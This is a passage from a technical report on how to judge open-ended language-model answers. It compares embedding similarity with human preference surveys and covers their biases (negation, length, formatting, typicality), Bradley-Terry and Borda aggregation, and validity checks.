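A low score can be just as misleading. Suppose a resident who became a planner proposes a clinic for the school site, and the three-number encoder from the previous section gives this answer the embedding (2, −2, 1). The answer's similarity is 0 to "housing" and −0.11 to "a park", so its average over the ten replies, six for housing and four for a park, is −0.04.

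If an eleventh resident replies "a clinic", the average rises only to 0.05, but the similarity to the closest reference goes from 0 to 1.00, even though the proposal is the same.

Whether the original score was wrong depends on its purpose. As a measure of closeness to those ten replies, −0.04 is correct. It becomes an error if the evaluator takes it to mean that the clinic is a bad idea, or that nobody in town wants one. The second mistake is easy to make with few references. If a share p of the population would give an answer, the probability that n randomly chosen people all fail to mention it is:

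P(missing) = (1 − p)ⁿ

For an answer that 5% of residents would give, this is 60% with ten references and 8% with fifty.

*References Matter* (2025) tested whether adding references brings automatic scores closer to human ratings on two collections of summaries. More references consistently improved agreement on one collection, but made no difference or slightly reduced agreement on the other. Summaries of the same document share much of their content, so an open-ended question may need many more references to cover all the common answers.

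On medical questions, embedding similarity can differ widely from expert ratings even with several expert references. For *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) collected reference answers from medical professionals, usually two or more per question, and had experts rate answers from automatic systems. Even when BERTScore used the closest reference, its correlation with the experts' overall ratings, averaged over three correlation measures, was 0.33, 0.41 and 0.22 on the three English collections. These correlations reflect both kinds of error, since a medically wrong answer can be worded like a reference and a sound one can take a different approach.

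### Do people find the same answers similar?

It is fairer to test a similarity score against people's judgments of how similar the same texts are than against quality ratings, because the score isn't meant to measure quality.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, recruited 2,976 people to compare answers from three small open models. Each model answered its share of 100 prompts ten times. For each distinct pair of answers to the same prompt, at least five people rated similarity of meaning on a six-point scale. Across all pairs, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.75 for USE and 0.71 for BERTScore, which both use embeddings. It was 0.74 for BLEU, which counts shared word sequences instead.

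These figures are less reassuring than they look because half of the prompts were reading-comprehension questions about a short story. Answers to such questions are brief and often identical, and identical answers are easy for any measure to compare. On real prompts that people had sent to chatbots, the correlations for individual models and measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.70.

The study by Qiu and colleagues includes 90 pairs of chatbot answers, which are closer to the open-ended answers this report covers. On those pairs, BLEU matched people's ratings of similarity in meaning better than whole-answer embeddings did, with a rank correlation of 0.54 against 0.42. One pair had a cosine similarity of 0.85, but people rated it 3 out of 5 for similarity in meaning and 2 out of 5 overall.

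People's overall similarity ratings depended mostly on meaning, but also separately on form. Whether an answer used a list, for instance, clearly affected how similar people thought its form was. Embedding similarity had almost no relation to the ratings of form, with a correlation of 0.14 that could be chance, and little relation to differences in length. Topic and wording are therefore the main concerns with whole-answer embeddings, while length matters more for BERTScore precision.

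Both studies used only answers written by language models. Human answers may vary more in style, which could make embedding similarity match people's judgments better or worse.

### Repairs

The most direct fix is to train the encoder on negations. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) trained all-mpnet-base-v2 on pairs of sentences that were either paraphrases or negations. On a test using errors in translated sentences, the encoder's sensitivity to negations rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Its sensitivity to changed numbers rose only from 0.01 to 0.02, and its sensitivity to replaced names fell from 0.12 to 0.04. The new encoder was also worse at grouping texts by topic and finding relevant documents.

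Sparacino and colleagues found the same trade-off. Training cut the share of wrong-side arguments from 39.7% to 2%, but on another set of arguments, the share that took the right side on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. A more balanced mix of training examples reduced this problem for encoders that were powerful enough.

Blair and colleagues trained encoders on artificial cases similar to their hard ones. Accuracy on the hard cases rose from 48% to 80% for sentence-T5-XL, but only from 8% to 27% for all-mpnet-base-v2. Accuracy on ordinary statements rose much less, from 65% to 69% for sentence-T5-XL and from 58% to 59% for all-mpnet-base-v2. An evaluator who chose a retrained encoder by its score on artificial cases would overestimate how well it performs on real answers.

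Other repairs leave the encoder alone and change how much each dimension of the embedding counts. Cao measures how much each dimension helps to separate paraphrases from negations, and gives the helpful ones more weight. The weights apply only where negation matters, so the original embedding can still be used to find texts on the same topic.

Blair and colleagues also used people's votes on a topic to learn which combinations of numbers in an embedding track agreement on that topic. This raised sentence-T5-XL to 78% on ordinary statements and 81% on the hard cases, without any training on hard cases. The result supports Frias's finding that embeddings contain information about meaning that a plain cosine hides. The method requires votes on each topic, though about 50 labeled comparisons were enough to beat the retrained encoder.

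Li and colleagues suggest subtracting the effect of topic. The evaluator has a language model rewrite the answer without its opinion, scores this neutral version against the reference, and subtracts that score from the original one. In the earlier example, removing the opinion from "We should not build housing there" gives (0, 4, 8), which has a similarity of 0.994 to the reference, so the adjusted score is 0.975 − 0.994, or about −0.02. For the reworded answer in favor of flats, it is 0.802 − 0.795, or about +0.01. The signs are now right, but the adjusted scores are so close to zero that a small error in the rewrite could reverse them.

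Entailment models classify whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither, so they can in principle tell "build housing" from "don't build housing". But most acceptable answers to an open-ended question neither support nor contradict a given reference. Krishnappa and colleagues compared each sentence of the language models' answers with each human reply and found support in only 1.9% to 3.6% of cases, though this was still four to seven times the rate for mismatched answers. Contradictions were less useful, because the entailment model also found them in 24% of mismatched pairs. An entailment model can detect an answer that reverses a particular reference, but it is little help in judging a suggestion, such as a clinic, that no reference mentions.

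Comparing texts statement by statement keeps a shared topic from hiding differences between their claims. This may be why sentence-by-sentence matching came closer to people's ratings in the study by Qiu and colleagues. But adding "not" to a sentence still changes its embedding only slightly, so the method is better at distinguishing answers that make different points than answers that make opposite ones.

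Some researchers have stopped using embeddings to tell opposing claims apart. *ArguAgent* (2026), a project on classroom discussion, needed to sort students by whether they thought all objects change shape. Embeddings placed "Objects DO change shape" close to "Objects DON'T change shape", and in a preliminary check a language model separated such claims more reliably. An evaluator who prefers embeddings because they take less compute can test them on the question being evaluated by writing a reversal and a paraphrase of each of several reference answers, changing about the same number of words in both, and checking which the encoder places closer to the original.

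## How do preference surveys score answers, and when do they mislead?

People can see at once that "build housing" and "don't build housing" are opposites, so a preference survey avoids the worst errors of embedding similarity. But a confident tone or neat formatting can sway respondents, and averaging their votes can hide how much they disagree.

### Ratings and pairwise choices

Evaluators collect preferences in two main formats. On a rating scale, a person scores one answer, often from 1 to 5. In a pairwise choice, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks one.

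In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used both formats for Infinity-Chat, a dataset based on open-ended questions people had asked a chatbot. Raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for "overall high quality for achieving the user's goal", where 1 was a complete failure and 5 fully met or exceeded expectations. For pairs, they chose from five options, ranging from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with "similar" in the middle. Raters were instructed to follow their intuition if they were unsure.

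Ratings let an evaluator compare answers that nobody has read side by side. But people use the scale differently, so a strict rater's 3 may mean the same as a generous rater's 4. A pairwise choice avoids that problem, but it doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were bad. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) combined the formats in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* by showing two answers together and collecting a separate score for each.

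Summarizing ratings as an average loses a lot of information, since an answer that everyone rates 3 has the same average as one that half the raters give a 1 and the other half a 5. For pairwise choices, the usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. The win rate depends on the opponent, so winning 65% of the time against a weak model may be less impressive than winning 45% against a strong one.

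### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model uses pairwise results to place many language models on one scale, including models that never faced each other. It gives each model a strength, s, and assumes that the probability of A beating B is:

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

Only the difference between the strengths matters. If P is A's win rate against B, the difference is:

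s_A − s_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

A 65% win rate is therefore a gap of ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62, and a 50% win rate is a gap of 0. If A beats B 65% of the time and B beats a third model, C, 65% of the time, the two gaps add up to 1.24. The formula then predicts that A would beat C about 78% of the time, even if no rater has compared them.

With real votes, a program finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. These estimates can be quite uncertain. If A wins 65 of 100 independent comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be between 56% and 74%, which corresponds to a strength gap of 0.23 to 1.06.

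The formula also works for single answers. Developers use it to train reward models, which learn from people's choices to predict how highly people would score a new answer.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a single score, so it can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

### What raters are asked, and who they are

Suppose a resident who wants a park on the old school site reads two answers. One is a well-organized plan for housing, and the other is a hurried note, "park please, the kids have nowhere to go". The resident might think that the plan is better but that the note sounds more human and is closer to their own view. The winner depends on the question:

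| Question | What a win shows |
|---|---|
| "Which answer is better?" | Quality, by the rater's own standards |
| "Which answer sounds more human?" | Resemblance to the rater's idea of human writing |
| "Which answer represents your view?" | Agreement with the rater's opinion |
| "Which answer would other people prefer?" | The rater's guess about other people |

An evaluator who asks which answer is better can't use the result as evidence that the model represents the town. (Some surveys do ask people whether they feel represented, and a later section covers them.)

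The last question in the table is useful when the right raters are hard to find. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to suit the tastes of particular subreddits, the communities on the discussion site Reddit, using more than a million pairs of comments. In each pair, the preferred comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other, even though it was posted later and had less time to collect them.

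The researchers couldn't recruit enough members of each community to vote in their test of the model, so they hired people who resembled the members, such as women active on Reddit for r/AskWomen. Of these raters, 58% used the subreddit at least occasionally and 13% used it daily. Raters who were new to a community spent 5 to 10 minutes browsing it and noting which comments got upvotes.

The raters then chose which of two answers was likely to get more upvotes in that community. The model given the subreddit's name won 46.5% of the votes, a similar model without it won 37.1%, and the rest were ties. Dropping the ties gives the first model a win rate of 56%, and counting each tie as half a win gives 55%.

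The wording makes sense for outsiders, who can guess what a community likes but can't report a member's preference. But the survey then measures those guesses. On r/Conservative, the model that knew the community won by 50.6% to 27.6%. Its answers may reflect what conservatives on Reddit like, or what a newcomer expects them to like. Comparing the votes of regular users and newcomers would help show which.

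Agreement among the raters was modest, with a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even that figure may be too high, because when a subreddit had more than three raters, Kumar and colleagues kept only the three who agreed most. This removes noise, but it can also remove people with a legitimate minority view. The researchers acknowledge that the raters' preferences may not hold generally.

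Some evidence suggests that the choice of community matters. When the researchers gave their model the name of a random community from the same broad topic, its answers won 41% to 48% of comparisons with answers written for the correct community. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and in the smaller human survey it agreed with the human majority about 70% of the time.

Even a large survey covers a particular group of people. Infinity-Chat had 2,296 raters, all fluent in English, and about 85% of those who disclosed their details came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Their average rating shows what this group likes, and finding out what another group likes would require surveying that group.

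### A confident tone can hide errors

People who rate an answer's overall quality may give too little weight to whether it is true. Hosking and colleagues asked one group to rate 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides by whatever criteria the raters thought important, and another group to mark ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and errors in repeating information from the request lowered it much less.

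The researchers then tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. They gave several language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively, and collected 1,500 texts. Ordinary raters marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The raters missed some of the factual errors the researchers found, and missed more in assertive texts. The raters reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer.

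Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality, at 0.68. This is weaker evidence of bias than the error counts, because good answers may simply sound more confident. The error counts compare what raters noticed with what a careful check found, but the researchers did that check themselves and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. To test whether raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues showed some of them an answer that a model had written for a different request. The raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though neither property depends on the request. A bad first impression seems to have influenced their more specific judgments. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, several examples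 and knowledgeable raters would partly reduce this effect.

The study used models from 2023 and earlier, such as Llama 2, so the size of the effect may differ for current models. But the weakness it found is in the raters, and better models don't remove it. Tone could also matter for questions of opinion, which have fewer facts to check. Raters with no strong view about a site may prefer a firm "The town needs housing" to "Maybe a park?"

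### Length and formatting

Longer answers often win, and evaluators have tried to correct for this statistically. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the best-known correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) summarizes. It adjusts scores on *AlpacaEval*, an automatic test in which a language model, instead of human raters, judges each answer against one from a standard opponent. The evaluator fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model being tested and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting the length difference to zero then estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

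In Bradley-Terry terms, a simple version is:

gap = difference in strength + λ × difference in length

Suppose a model wins 65% of the time, a log-odds gap of 0.62, and its answers are 100 words longer than its opponent's. If, by the regression's estimate, 100 extra words add 0.40 to the gap, the difference in strength is 0.62 − 0.40 = 0.22, and the corrected win rate is about 55%.

Correcting for answer length raised the rank correlation between *AlpacaEval* and Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that *AlpacaEval*'s model judge gave length more weight than people do. It doesn't show that people are wrong to like longer answers, because Chatbot Arena voters may favor them too.

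*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) argues that the correction can go too far. It gives win rates for three versions of GPT-4's answers, first against *AlpacaEval*'s standard opponent and then against opponents of similar length:

| GPT-4's answers | People | Model judge | Model judge, corrected for length | People, opponent of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
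| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Quality-enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The corrected win rates are much further than the uncorrected ones from people's choices in the first column. But this comparison is partly unfair, because the correction estimates win rates at equal length, while people saw answers of unequal length. Compared with the last column, which is a better standard, the corrected rates are close for detailed answers and somewhat too high for concise ones.

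The regression adjustment for length still fails for the quality-enhanced answers, because it removes an advantage that people still see when answers are equally long. This probably happens because some of the extra length was useful content, and the regression attributed the benefit of that content to length. Matching the lengths before anyone votes avoids having to estimate the effect of length, but it requires opponents' answers at several lengths.

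Formatting raises a similar problem. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people read 30 pairs of responses, in which one response used markdown (formatting such as headings and bullet points), and chose the response they would prefer to read and use. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, but with only 60 votes, that is consistent with no preference. On the same pairs, four of five model judges chose markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Replacing people with a model judge may therefore produce scores that favor formatting much more than people do.

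People's overall preferences can also depend on more than the content of individual statements. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judged comments by an AI and by a human annotator on language that demeans disabled people. They agreed with individual sentences from each about equally often, 72.3% of the time on average. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI, 23.4% preferred the human and 32.7% had no preference. The researchers attribute the AI's lead to its style and structure. The similar agreement rates fit that explanation, but the study did not vary style independently of content.

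Whether this is a bias depends on the purpose of the survey. Raters can reasonably prefer a set of instructions because it is clearly formatted, but formatting is weak evidence that an answer represents residents' opinions, especially if the residents typed theirs on a phone. Showing raters all the answers in the same plain format removes some of the difference, but not differences in how well people write.

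### Familiar text has an advantage

Typicality bias is people's tendency to prefer familiar, conventional text over equally good unusual text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to process. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) tested whether ratings of language models show the same tendency.

They measured typicality with a base model, which is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained on human preferences. The higher the probability the base model gives to an answer, the more typical the answer is. They then treated each rating as a sum of two main parts:

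score = usefulness + α × log-probability of the answer

If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful answers tends to get the higher score.

The researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to test whether the more typical answer in each pair got the higher helpfulness rating. They measured typicality by average log-probability per token. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

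An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher rating. It won about 59% of the time, 17 to 19 percentage points more often than its rival. The effect is large enough to change a close ranking, but an unusual answer can still win if it is clearly better.

The main weakness of this test is that equally correct answers may differ in other ways. The more typical answer might be clearer or more complete, which would give raters a good reason to call it more helpful. A second analysis, which used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, gave an α of 0.46 to 0.49 but has the same weakness. A stronger test would have people compare an ordinary and an unusual version of the same idea, written equally clearly.

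In another check on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence because it doesn't hold quality constant at all, and GPT-4 made the choices in one dataset.

Typicality bias can also reduce the variety of a model's answers, because developers train models on people's preferences. *Verbalized Sampling* shows that if several answers are equally useful, ideal training raises each one's original probability to a power, γ, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

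γ = 1 + α / β

Here, β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. If the base model writes "housing" 60% of the time and "a park" 40%, a γ of 2 changes the split to 69% and 31%, and a γ of 5 changes it to 88% and 12%. The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula because it is based on the average per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

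This mechanism would remain even if developers learned people's preferences perfectly, but it probably doesn't fully explain the lost variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) review earlier work and note that models lose variety at different stages of training. Some lose most of it while learning from example answers, before any training on preferences.

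### An average can hide a split

Suppose raters choose between two answers, X and Y. A group that makes up 60% of the raters chooses X nine times in ten, and the remaining 40% choose X only two times in ten. The overall win rate for X is:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The Bradley-Terry gap is 2.20 in X's favor in the larger group of raters and 1.39 in Y's favor in the smaller one. X's overall win rate of 62% corresponds to a gap of 0.49, which suggests a mild preference for X that none of these raters has.

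Answer X can receive 62% of the votes because groups of raters have different preferences, or because every rater chooses X 62% of the time. If each rater votes only once, adding more raters can't distinguish the two cases, because each new vote has a 62% chance of going to X in both. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs several votes from each rater or some information about which group each rater belongs to.

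Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show how Bradley-Terry handles this kind of disagreement. They call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is, "hidden context". They prove that, with unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their Borda count, which is each answer's average win rate against the other answers.

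The Borda count can produce a winner that most people would not choose. Suppose 60% of a town's residents rank housing first, a park second and a clinic third, while the other 40% rank the park first, the clinic second and housing third:

| Answer | Against housing | Against a park | Against a clinic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Park | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
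| Clinic | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The park ranks first, even though 60% of residents prefer housing to everything else. The Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that the park would beat housing about 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. If the evaluator leaves out the clinic, housing wins. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the survey.

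This result can reasonably be defended as a way for a town to decide, since nobody ranks the park last and it may be a good compromise. But an evaluator who runs a standard Bradley-Terry program adopts that view, perhaps without meaning to. A Borda count can also give voters a reason to misreport their preferences. Supporters of housing, for instance, could rank the park last to lower its score.

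Pairwise votes also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If mentioning it makes an answer 1 point less useful to 80% of users and 10 points more useful to the other 20%, average usefulness rises by 1.2 points, but the answer still loses 80% of the votes. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average usefulness from pairwise choices alone, however many votes it has.

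An average of ratings would count the strong preferences of low-income students if people used the scale the same way. It could also give too much influence to a few people with extreme views, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

When people's choices vary only because of random noise that affects every answer alike, Bradley-Terry can pool them and still generally rank answers by their average usefulness. But it is hard to tell random noise from a real division between groups.

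The researchers address this by estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, without telling the program which was which. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness votes alone and 77% for the harmlessness votes alone, but only 53% for the two together. The method can detect that something is dividing the raters, but it doesn't identify the cause, so someone still has to read the contested answers and decide what to do about them.

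### Infinity-Chat: 25 raters for every item

Most preference datasets have too few votes per answer to show how much people disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments for every item in their survey, or 31,250 in total. People rated 15 answers to each of 50 questions (18,750 ratings) and compared 10 pairs of answers to each question (12,500 choices).

They measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is higher when people spread their votes over more options:

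H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here, p is the share of raters who chose each option. Entropy is 0 if all 25 choose the same option, 1 if they split evenly between two options, and about 2.32 if they split evenly among all five.

For pairs of answers, the entropies clustered toward the high end of the range. On some pairs, votes were spread almost evenly over all five options, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Ratings of single answers showed a similar pattern. Entropy exaggerates some disagreements because it ignores the order of the options, so a split between 3 and 4 counts as much as a split between 1 and 5. Each person also voted only once on each item, so we can't tell from the figures whether the raters belonged to stable groups with different tastes or were unsure.

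The researchers then tested how well automatic scores matched the average human rating. They used six reward models and four model judges (two language models, each with two sets of instructions). Over all 750 answers, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.33 for the reward models and 0.31 for the judges. It was slightly higher, at 0.36, for a language model's estimate of how predictable the text was. This fits with typicality bias, though predictable text may also be better written.

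Jiang and colleagues report that the match was worse for answers of similar quality and for answers on which raters disagreed. They tried several ways of selecting such answers, and the choice of method makes a considerable difference:

| Answers | Reward models | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| The 40% with the most similar ratings, across all questions | 0.096 | 0.121 |
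| The 40% with the most similar ratings, within each question | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| The 60 most contested, by entropy | 0.175 | 0.276 |
| The 60 most contested, by share of raters outside the majority | 0.322 | 0.281 |

The researchers describe their findings as consistent across methods. For model judges, the correlation is slightly lower for contested answers in every row. For reward models, the drop almost disappears when answers are compared only within each question or when disagreement is defined as the share outside the majority.

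Some of the decline is also statistical. A correlation measures how well one score follows differences in another, so it tends to fall when the evaluator selects answers with almost the same human rating. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2. When answers' averages differ by less than that, their order is mostly chance, and even a perfect reward model couldn't predict it.

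Jiang and colleagues are concerned that a reward model may give very different scores to answers that people like equally. The correlations don't test this directly. A better test would put the reward model's scores and the average human ratings on the same scale, then compare how far apart the answers are on each measure. If the reward scores differ much more, an evaluator who uses them instead of a survey will report a clear winner where people saw two equally good answers.

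## What does agreement between the two measures show?

High human ratings and high embedding similarity to human-written answers can agree for reasons unrelated to the claim an evaluator wants to make. The agreement looks like independent confirmation because the two measures have different weaknesses. For example, a reader notices a "not" that barely changes an answer's embedding, and formatting that impresses a reader seems to have little effect on the embedding.

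### Ways of combining the measures

The simplest approach is to report both scores. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) recommends using several evaluation methods and publishing the correlation between them, since how well automatic scores match human judgments varies with the task. Many evaluators don't follow this advice. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) surveyed how researchers use automatic metrics and listed missing correlations with human judgments among the significant shortcomings.

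Some evaluators merge the scores into one. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *SGSimEval*, evaluate AI systems that write academic literature surveys by comparing their work with 80 highly cited surveys by people. If Q is the quality of a generated survey on a scale up to 5, and σ is its embedding similarity to the human survey on the same topic, one version of the merged score is:

merged score = σ × 5 + (1 − σ) × Q

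This version treats the human survey as perfect, so greater similarity always raises the merged score unless the quality score is already 5. A poor survey that resembles the human one can therefore score the same as a good survey that doesn't. For example, a survey with a quality of 2 and a similarity of 0.6 scores 3.8, and so does one with a quality of 3.5 and a similarity of 0.2. Merging can also change a ranking. The system InteractiveSurvey led LLMxMapReduce-V2 by 3.31 to 3.28 on average quality, but trailed it by 4.00 to 4.19 after merging.

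A second version replaces the 5 with the human survey's quality score. Similarity then lowers the score of anything better than the human survey. For example, a system called AutoSurvey chose references that scored 3.39 for relevance, compared with 2.84 for the human references. Merging reduced AutoSurvey's score to 3.14.

Guo and colleagues want to capture human preferences, but they use a language model to score quality. They check consistency with human preferences using pairwise comparisons that were also made by language models. They acknowledge the risk of circular reasoning and call for comparisons with expert scores.

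Evaluators can also use human ratings to validate an automatic score. They collect ratings for a sample of answers, check that the score correlates with them, and then use the score alone. Wei (2019) argues in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* that the use of automatic metrics depends entirely on such studies.

Random error limits how high this correlation can be. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, give the standard result from the theory of educational testing:

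highest possible correlation = √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't random error. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.64, their expected correlation with even an error-free similarity score is at most 0.8. A modest correlation may therefore reflect noisy ratings rather than a bad similarity score.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

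Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a test needs two kinds of support. It has convergent validity if it agrees with independent ways of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if it doesn't correlate too highly with measures of other traits.

Agreement alone doesn't show that two measures capture the intended trait, because every score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. In one study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyze, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. The researchers also measured both traits with a word-association test. Courtesy scores on that test correlated at 0.13 with the peer ratings of courtesy and at 0.14 with those of honesty. The test was fairly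 unreliable, but the peer ratings seem to have reflected general impressions of a child more than either trait.

Campbell and Fiske therefore ask researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and check four things:

- Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree well above chance.
- They should agree more than measures that share neither a trait nor a method.
- They should also agree more than measures of different traits by the same method.
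- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

For open-ended answers, the smallest suitable design would look like this:

| What the evaluator measures | With embeddings | With people |
|---|---|---|
| How acceptable single answers are | Reference similarity | Preference rating |
| How varied a set of answers is | Average distance between answers | Rating of the set's variety |

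An evaluator with the usual two measures has only the first row. Campbell and Fiske call such a result a fragment and warn that it tends to hide problems. Even a high correlation between reference similarity and preference ratings can't show that either one measures variety.

Xiao and colleagues applied this framework to summaries by 17 models, which three experts had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. One expert's coherence ratings correlated slightly more strongly with the same expert's relevance ratings (0.71) than with another expert's coherence ratings (0.69). The experts may have been partly rating the same quality under two names, although in a further analysis four separate but related qualities fitted the data well.

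The problem was worse with a language model judge. Its coherence score correlated at 0.65 with the experts' judgments of coherence, but at 0.75 with their judgments of both fluency and relevance. Someone who checked only the first correlation would conclude that the judge measured coherence fairly well.

Psychologists still use the framework. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh and colleagues extend it to correlations between underlying traits, which a statistical model estimates from several indicators of each trait.

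### What both measures reward

Agreement supports a claim only if the measures don't share a cause other than the thing claimed. Reference similarity and preference ratings have at least three causes in common:

- **Staying on topic.** An answer to a different question is far from every reference, and raters mark it down.
- **Fluency.** Garbled text is hard for an encoder to match and unpleasant to read.
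- **Typicality.** A conventional answer can be close to many reference answers at once, and people tend to prefer familiar text, as the ratings in HelpSteer suggested.

Whether a shared cause is a problem depends on the claim. An effect of topic on both scores is what an evaluator needs if they only want to know whether a chatbot stays on topic, but it is not evidence that the chatbot represents a town's range of opinions.

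A simple model shows how strongly one shared cause can make the scores agree. Let T be an answer's typicality, and let e₁ and e₂ be independent noise:

similarity = T + e₁

rating = T + e₂

If T and both noise terms have a variance of 1, the correlation across single answers is:

1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

Now suppose an evaluator asks each model 25 questions and compares the models' average scores. If typicality is a fixed trait of each model, averaging leaves T unchanged but reduces the variance of the noise to 1/25. The correlation across models becomes:

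1 / (1 + 1/25) ≈ 0.96

The measures are as noisy as before, but their averages now agree almost perfectly. Adding questions would bring the correlation even closer to 1, but would improve the scores only as measures of typicality.

The size of this effect depends on the assumption that typicality is a fixed trait. If it varied only from answer to answer, with no lasting differences between models, averaging would shrink T as much as the noise and the correlation would stay at 0.5. But if lasting differences made up even a fifth of the variance in typicality, the correlation after 25 questions would be about 0.85.

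These equations do not include diversity. If typicality and diversity had a correlation of −0.8 across models, each average score would have a correlation of about −0.78 with diversity. The two measures would then agree with each other but tend to rank the least varied models highest.

These figures come from a large group of models. With only five models, two unrelated scores would have a correlation above 0.88 or below −0.88 about one time in twenty, so a high correlation across a handful of models may be due to chance.

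### How closely the measures agree in practice

Embedding similarity often predicts which summary people prefer. *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tested this on 64,832 human choices, each between two summaries of a Reddit post. It predicted that people would choose the summary whose embedding was closer to the post's. The prediction was right 67% to 71% of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of four simpler measures, which counts the character edits needed to turn one text into another, was right 61% of the time.

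The benchmark's headline score of 0.682 for human preference is easy to misread as an accuracy. It averages the results on pairwise choices with correlations that Goel and colleagues rescale as 0.5 × (r + 1), so a measure with no relation to people's ratings gets 0.5. Undoing the rescaling gives these correlations between the best encoder's similarity scores and human ratings:

| Rated quality of the summary | Correlation |
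|---|---|
| Overall | 0.39 |
| Coverage | 0.38 |
| Accuracy | 0.26 |
| Coherence | 0.19 |

Coverage plausibly raises both measures here, because a summary that includes more of the post is closer to it in embedding space, and people want summaries to be complete. The agreement is therefore useful evidence about summaries, but weaker evidence about questions such as what to do with the old school, which have no source text to cover.

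Garcés Arias studied a more open-ended task, in which a language model continued 50 news and encyclopedia passages using each of five methods of choosing the next token, producing 250 texts. Two people rated each text from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.53 and a weighted kappa of 0.32, although 83% of their pairs of ratings were within one point of each other. The 83% figure also includes their ratings of 50 human continuations.

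The average rating can still be useful despite this low agreement. If the raters' errors are independent, the average of their two scores has a reliability of about 0.69, so an error-free automatic score could correlate with it at up to roughly 0.83. But the choice of rater can change the result a lot. One score, which compares a text's predictability and repetition with those of the human continuation, correlated at 0.55 with one rater and 0.30 with the other.

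The study also offers some evidence that typicality affects ratings. Garcés Arias measured how much each text's predictability and repetition changed as it went on, then calculated how typical that pattern was among thousands of human texts. Texts with more typical patterns got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.34 over the first 64 tokens and 0.57 over the first 128. The 128-token analysis included fewer texts because many were too short.

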